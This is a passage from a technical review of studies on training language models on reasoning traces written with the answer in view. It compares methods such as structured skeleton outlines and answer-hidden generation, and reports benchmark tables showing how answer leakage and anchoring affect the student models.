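The alternative, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR), has the model write an outline before the full reasoning. Each line of the outline has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference or evaluation, and briefly describes a step without giving its result (for example, "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). In a second version, SSR-D, a large model trained to write in this format generates the outlines and reasoning for the student models.

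The model still sees the reply during both steps. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much information about the reply can pass through the outline, but not on how much can enter the reasoning directly. Even the outline can reveal a short answer. With eight possible tags, each line's tag can carry up to 3 bits, so the tags of a ten-line outline could carry 30 bits. That is little compared with a long reply, but far more than is needed to identify one of five choices.

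The researchers trained four student models on 100,000 examples from each method. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. ArenaHard consists of open-ended requests and MultiChallenge of long conversations, both similar to the training data. GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, test how well the training carries over to different tasks.

| Training reasoning | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
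|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| No restriction | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Do not reveal it, with threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

SSR-D had the best score of any training method for all four students on ArenaHard and MultiChallenge. With the larger Qwen3-32B, it raised the GPQA-Diamond score slightly, from 64.1 untrained to 65.2, but the AIME score still fell from 73.3 to 59.2.

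It is less clear that lower anchoring caused the improvement. The prohibitions raised trajectory anchoring, yet they improved ArenaHard scores for all four students, and MultiChallenge was the only benchmark on which they consistently lowered scores. The SSR prompt is also much longer than the others and includes instructions to write comparisons, caveats and checks, which might make the reasoning better training material regardless of how anchored it is. SSR-D has a further advantage because its teacher learned from reasoning that Qwen3-Max wrote.

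The large fall on AIME doesn't show that seeing the reply was harmful either, because Peng and colleagues note that their training data lacked comparable mathematics, and the table includes no student trained on reasoning written without the reply. In a smaller experiment with such a student, training on unaided reasoning from Qwen3-Max-Preview gave an ArenaHard score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for unrestricted reasoning written with the reply in view and 48.2 for SSR.

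### Isolating the effect of the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a much cleaner comparison in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for 935 maths problems, once from the problem alone and once with the correct answer supplied and an instruction to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only reasoning with a correct final answer, then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. They also varied the instruction that came with the answer.

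| Training reasoning | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1% |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9% |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, with two more neutral instructions | 93.7% and 94.3% |

Before this training, the model scored 95.2%, so training on reasoning written towards a known answer made it much worse. On AIME problems, accuracy was 44.4% after this training and 71.7% after training on unaided reasoning. Length did not explain the difference, since training on unaided reasoning cut to the same length still gave 95.0% on MATH-500. Asking the model to reach the known answer caused most of the harm, while merely including the answer in the prompt lowered accuracy by about a point. This fits the argument from Bayes' rule, because a model that still derives the answer writes much as it would have without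 seeing it.

The students also learned to state an answer early. When Lee and colleagues trained a student only on reasoning that gave the answer in its first fifth, accuracy fell to 64.2%. Deleting the line where the answer first appeared raised accuracy to 88.8%. A student trained on reasoning for the same problems that was written without seeing the answer reached 94.0%.

Visible leakage therefore caused most of the damage in these texts, and removing it afterwards worked far better than Peng and colleagues' prohibitions. This may be partly because the answers were short, and a number is easier to cut out than the substance of a long reply. The remaining gap of about 5 points suggests that the answer had also shaped the rest of the reasoning.

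The harm ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models, each trained on its own reasoning. It was larger for models that were more likely to state the answer early when they could see it. Lee and colleagues found no clear loss on two multiple-choice tests, which may help explain why STaR did well on CommonsenseQA. But when they used STaR's method on maths problems, showing the answer only after a failed attempt, training on the added reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%.

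### Where showing the answer helps

Answer-conditioned reasoning can work well when the generator has something besides the answer to work from. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that require combining facts from several passages. A rewriting model checked the student model's draft reasoning against the passages and edited it. The rewriting model was given the correct answer only if the draft's answer was wrong.

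After training on the MuSiQue dataset, Qwen3-8B answered 58.4% of its test questions correctly, and 57.7% when Li and colleagues left out the repairs to wrong drafts. The repairs mattered more on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset Qwen3-8B had not trained on, where leaving them out cut accuracy from 68.6% to 62.6%. Hiding the drafts from the rewriting model lowered it to 48.3%. Li and colleagues did not test repairs by a model that couldn't see the correct answer, so their results support correcting wrong drafts but don't show that the repairing model needed to see the answer.

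Open-ended writing has no single correct answer to check, so developers can't just keep the successful attempts. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) describes working backwards from good finished texts to the reasoning that might have produced them, and reports strong results for a writing model trained this way. *TraceForge* (2026) also reconstructs reasoning from finished answers, in the style of the student model's family. It cites an earlier method, Trace Inversion. Training on that method's reconstructed reasoning worked better than training on answers alone, and sometimes better than training on the original reasoning, but gave weaker results on coding.

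The results of all these studies depend on what reasoning written from the answer is compared with. It often beats no reasoning or a failed draft, but Lee and colleagues compared it with correct, unaided reasoning about the same problems. Their replication of STaR's method is an exception, because the extra reasoning did harm even on problems the model had failed to solve unaided.

### When a predictable answer is a good sign

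Li and colleagues choose the version of the reasoning that leads an untrained copy of the student model to assign the highest probability to the correct answer. Peng and colleagues would count a high probability as a sign of anchoring. The numerator of their probabilistic score is essentially the same gain in log-probability that RORA treats as useful information, but without RORA's correction for words that leak the answer. A high score can therefore come from a good argument or from a leak.

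The score makes more sense for long replies. An LMArena request has many good replies, and valid reasoning about it shouldn't predict the wording of any particular one. Reasoning written from the question alone removed only about 0.3% of the uncertainty about Qwen3-Max's reply, compared with 5.8% for unrestricted reasoning written with the reply in view. For a maths problem with one correct answer, good reasoning written from the question alone should remove nearly all the uncertainty about the answer.

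The student's accuracy doesn't show whether the reasoning is good either. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined medical models trained on other models' reasoning. It found that their answers improved but their written reasoning contained more errors, even when it reached the correct answer both before and after training. If developers select this reasoning by whether its final answer is correct and train another model on it, they can pass the errors on.
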